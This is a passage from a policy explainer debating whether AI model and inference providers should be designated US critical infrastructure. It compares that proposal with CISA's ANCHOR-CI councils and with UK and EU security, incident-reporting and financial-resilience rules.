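Another objection is that the existing sectors are good enough. The *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (Biden, 2024) renewed the 16 sectors without adding space systems or the bioeconomy, although CISA had suggested evaluating both. ARI reports that officials saw no sense in a separate space sector because space was already so ingrained in the others. AI is at least as ingrained. ARI replies that space already had regulators, while AI has no comparable authority. That distinction is fair, but it could also justify giving an existing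 agency more power.

Matt Hayden, a former senior official for infrastructure security, told CyberScoop that he expects the government eventually to cover frontier models as critical infrastructure, possibly through the existing IT and telecommunications sectors. He also predicts that agencies will fight over which of them would lead a new sector. Maksimov favours CISA, but the Commerce and Treasury departments have had more influence over AI policy under the Trump administration.

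The third objection is that models are replaceable, as Hua's developers found when they lost Fable 5. This is a good reason not to treat any single model as indispensable, but it doesn't apply to a failure that affects several providers at once.

Designation could also favour large incumbents. If a security and reporting programme cost $2 million a year, it would take 10% of revenue at a host that earns $20 million, but 0.02% at a company that earns $10 billion. Large companies can also spare staff to sit on government councils, where they may influence the standards that smaller rivals have to meet. The American Security Project argues instead that today's overlapping rules drive concentration and that a single federal framework would reduce it. There are no good measurements of either effect.

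Exempting small providers would ease the burden, and is reasonable if the rule is meant to keep the country running. But a rule meant to protect customers' data has to cover them, because Dragos found some of the worst handling of prompts among very small sellers.

### What Washington is doing

AI was not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors in August 2026, and there has been little sign since that the president plans to add it. The procedure for adding it is fairly simple. ARI says a presidential memorandum would be enough, and the U.S. Code requires the government to publish any designation in the Federal Register.

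The Trump administration spent much of 2025 and 2026 replacing the old system of cooperation. In March 2025, President Trump ordered a review of all critical infrastructure policies, due that September, according to Mondaq's *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts*. The same month, the Department of Homeland Security abolished the council that had let companies discuss threats with officials in private. FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues that this disrupted the trust that frank discussion depended on.

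The replacement, ANCHOR-CI, began in July 2026. In the CyberScoop opinion piece *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA official writes that it allows councils for single sectors, industries and regions, as well as councils on threats that cross sectors, which could include AI threats. Hayden says ANCHOR-CI also lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors.

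ANCHOR-CI therefore offers a compromise. CISA could add OpenAI, Anthropic and a few large hosts to the IT sector and set up a council for them with power companies and hospitals. That would provide much of the coordination ARI wants without first defining an "AI sector". It would not include ARI's enforceable standards, and nobody yet knows how well the new councils will work.

Plans for an AI information-sharing centre are less advanced. CyberScoop reported in February 2026 that Nick Andersen, who has since become CISA's acting director, had discussed developing one. Such centres already serve banks and other industries by circulating technical details of attacks, which gives other companies some warning if the same intruder targets them.

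CISA would struggle to take on a demanding new sector. It lost about a third of its staff in the first year of the Trump administration (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). By September 2026, about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances. The agency is also hiring general infrastructure experts instead of sector specialists (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*).

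Andersen is also moving away from a sector-based approach to infrastructure. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* describes his plan to concentrate on "crown jewels", the systems whose loss would do the most damage. His plan is closer to the Mercatus Center's short list than to ARI's broad sector.

Elsewhere in the administration, officials mostly discuss AI as a tool for defending other infrastructure or a threat to it. *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, wants to use AI to defend critical infrastructure and has urged chief executives to monitor the agents they deploy there. The White House has set up an AI task force on cybersecurity risks, but CISA has been missing from public discussion of it, according to *As the White House touts its AI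 task force* (Geller, 2026). In late November the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced a coordinated campaign that includes modernising federal systems.

Even a well-staffed CISA might not make designation effective. CSC 2.0 (2023), a successor to a cybersecurity commission that Congress created, judged the lead agencies' performance "inconsistent at best and wholly deficient at worst". Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official, expects the government to eventually designate companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But he told CyberScoop that a new sector shouldn't simply be told to work like the other 16, because those are "all over the place".

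### How the UK and the EU approach it

The UK designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The designation, which resembles its American equivalent, gives operators a dedicated government team, priority access to the security agencies and help coordinating with the emergency services, but imposes no new legal duties. An AI developer benefits only if it owns or uses a British data centre.

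The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, is much closer to regulation. As introduced, it would require larger data centres to manage security risks, report serious incidents within 24 hours, follow up within 72 hours and tell customers who are likely to be affected. Regulators could impose fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious violations. They could also designate suppliers to essential services as critical. A company that provided the model for several hospitals' emergency departments might qualify, even if it rented all its machines.

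The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 requires medium-sized and large companies in listed sectors to manage security risks and plan for continuity. The list includes data centres and cloud services but doesn't mention AI models. However, the directive defines cloud computing broadly, as remote access to a flexible pool of shared computing resources, and its preamble includes software delivered as a service. A hosted model fits that description fairly well, though national authorities and courts would make the final decision. If they agreed, OpenAI or Anthropic would have duties in addition to those of the cloud company whose chips it rents.

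The EU's detailed rules for cloud services show what regulation could require. An incident is significant if it makes the service completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or limits it for over an hour for more than 5% of its EU users or a million of them, whichever is fewer. The Claude outage of September 3, which lasted nearly three hours, could well have met that test. If so, Anthropic would have had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. Where appropriate, it would also have had to tell its customers, who aren't informed by reports to CISA in the US.

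Financial law starts with the bank's duties rather than the supplier's. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, a bank that uses an outside service for an important function must have an exit plan and a contract that lets it inspect the supplier. These rules cover hosted models as well as databases. A bank that let one model approve all its loans would need a plan for approving them without it.

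DORA also lets EU authorities oversee suppliers that are critical to the financial system as a whole. Their first list, in November 2025, included 19 companies, among them the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft also develop models, but the authorities listed them as technology suppliers, not because of those models.

The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties", with rules on testing, incident reports and recovery. The rules took effect in January 2025, but they bind only suppliers that the Treasury designates. A year later Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had designated none, and urged it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

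| Rule | What it adds | Does it reach AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| US designation, as ARI proposes | Lead agency, shared information, reports to CISA | Yes |
| UK designation of data centres | Government support and priority in an emergency | Only through their data centres |
| UK bill, as introduced | Security duties, incident reports, fines | Possibly, as cloud companies or critical suppliers |
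| EU NIS2 directive | Security and continuity duties, incident reports, fines | Probably, if they sell hosted models |
| EU financial rules (DORA) | Exit plans for banks, oversight of critical suppliers | Through banks' contracts, or directly if listed |
| UK critical third parties | Testing, incident reports, recovery plans | Only if the Treasury designates them |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Protection of model weights, incident reports | Yes, if they sign and their models are among the most capable |

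### What the EU's AI code protects

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the only set of rules discussed here that was written specifically for model developers. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

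The code's security duties mainly concern the theft of model weights. Developers must keep a secure record of every place that stores the weights, restrict access to them and guard against insiders. These duties don't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. That exemption makes sense if the aim is to keep dangerous capabilities away from thieves, but not if it is to protect customers, because a weaker model can receive just as many medical records.

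Some of the required measures would incidentally protect customers. Controlling access to servers and monitoring staff, for example, makes prompts as well as weights harder to steal. But the code sets no limit on how long a provider keeps prompts, no standard for isolating customers from one another and no target for availability. Developers must report serious incidents, including any that cause serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. A four-hour outage that only delayed thousands of people would probably not count.

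In the EU, most of the protection for customers' data comes from other laws. The general data protection law, GDPR, requires a provider that handles personal data for a customer to report a breach to that customer without undue delay. GDPR doesn't protect source code or merger plans that contain no personal data. The rules on continuity of service come from NIS2 and, for banks, DORA.

### Where the sides really differ

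Both sides accept that AI providers are targets and that governments and companies should share warnings. They disagree about how much harm a long failure would do, whether creating a critical infrastructure sector for AI would improve the response, and how much regulation should follow.

Exercises could provide the missing evidence about harm. A hospital, a benefits office and an ambulance service could each work without any hosted model for a day, then for a week, and record which tasks stopped. If they managed with ordinary delays, ARI's claim that AI already bears the hallmarks of critical infrastructure would look premature. If ambulances arrived late or payments failed, it would be hard to argue that models are replaceable. The organisations would need to rehearse on simulated cases first, because the real test could hurt people.

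The dispute over existing rules should be easier to settle. CISA's final reporting rule will determine which inference providers must report incidents. If it covers the large ones, and a council under ANCHOR-CI gets warnings to them quickly, a separate sector would add little. The case for a dedicated lead agency becomes much stronger if no agency is clearly responsible for providers, or if they learn of the next gateway attack from the news before they get an official warning.

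Europe's experience could help test the fear about incumbents. If small European hosts lose customers or close after NIS2 reaches them, while similar hosts elsewhere keep growing, the Mercatus Center's warning about badly scoped rules would deserve more weight. If the European hosts survive and report breaches sooner, those who share its concern would have less reason to worry about cost. Rising energy prices or a shortage of chips could also drive hosts out of business, so counting closures alone wouldn't show whether NIS2 was responsible.

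Some of the disagreement is about values, so evidence won't settle it. Preparing for a rare national failure means paying for audits, spare capacity and staff that may never be needed. People who put great weight on the worst case could reasonably support designation now, before dependence becomes hard to reverse, while those who worry more about a permanent bureaucracy could just as reasonably wait. Under either position, customers should be told when a provider loses their data, and a government could require prompt notice without deciding whether inference is critical infrastructure.
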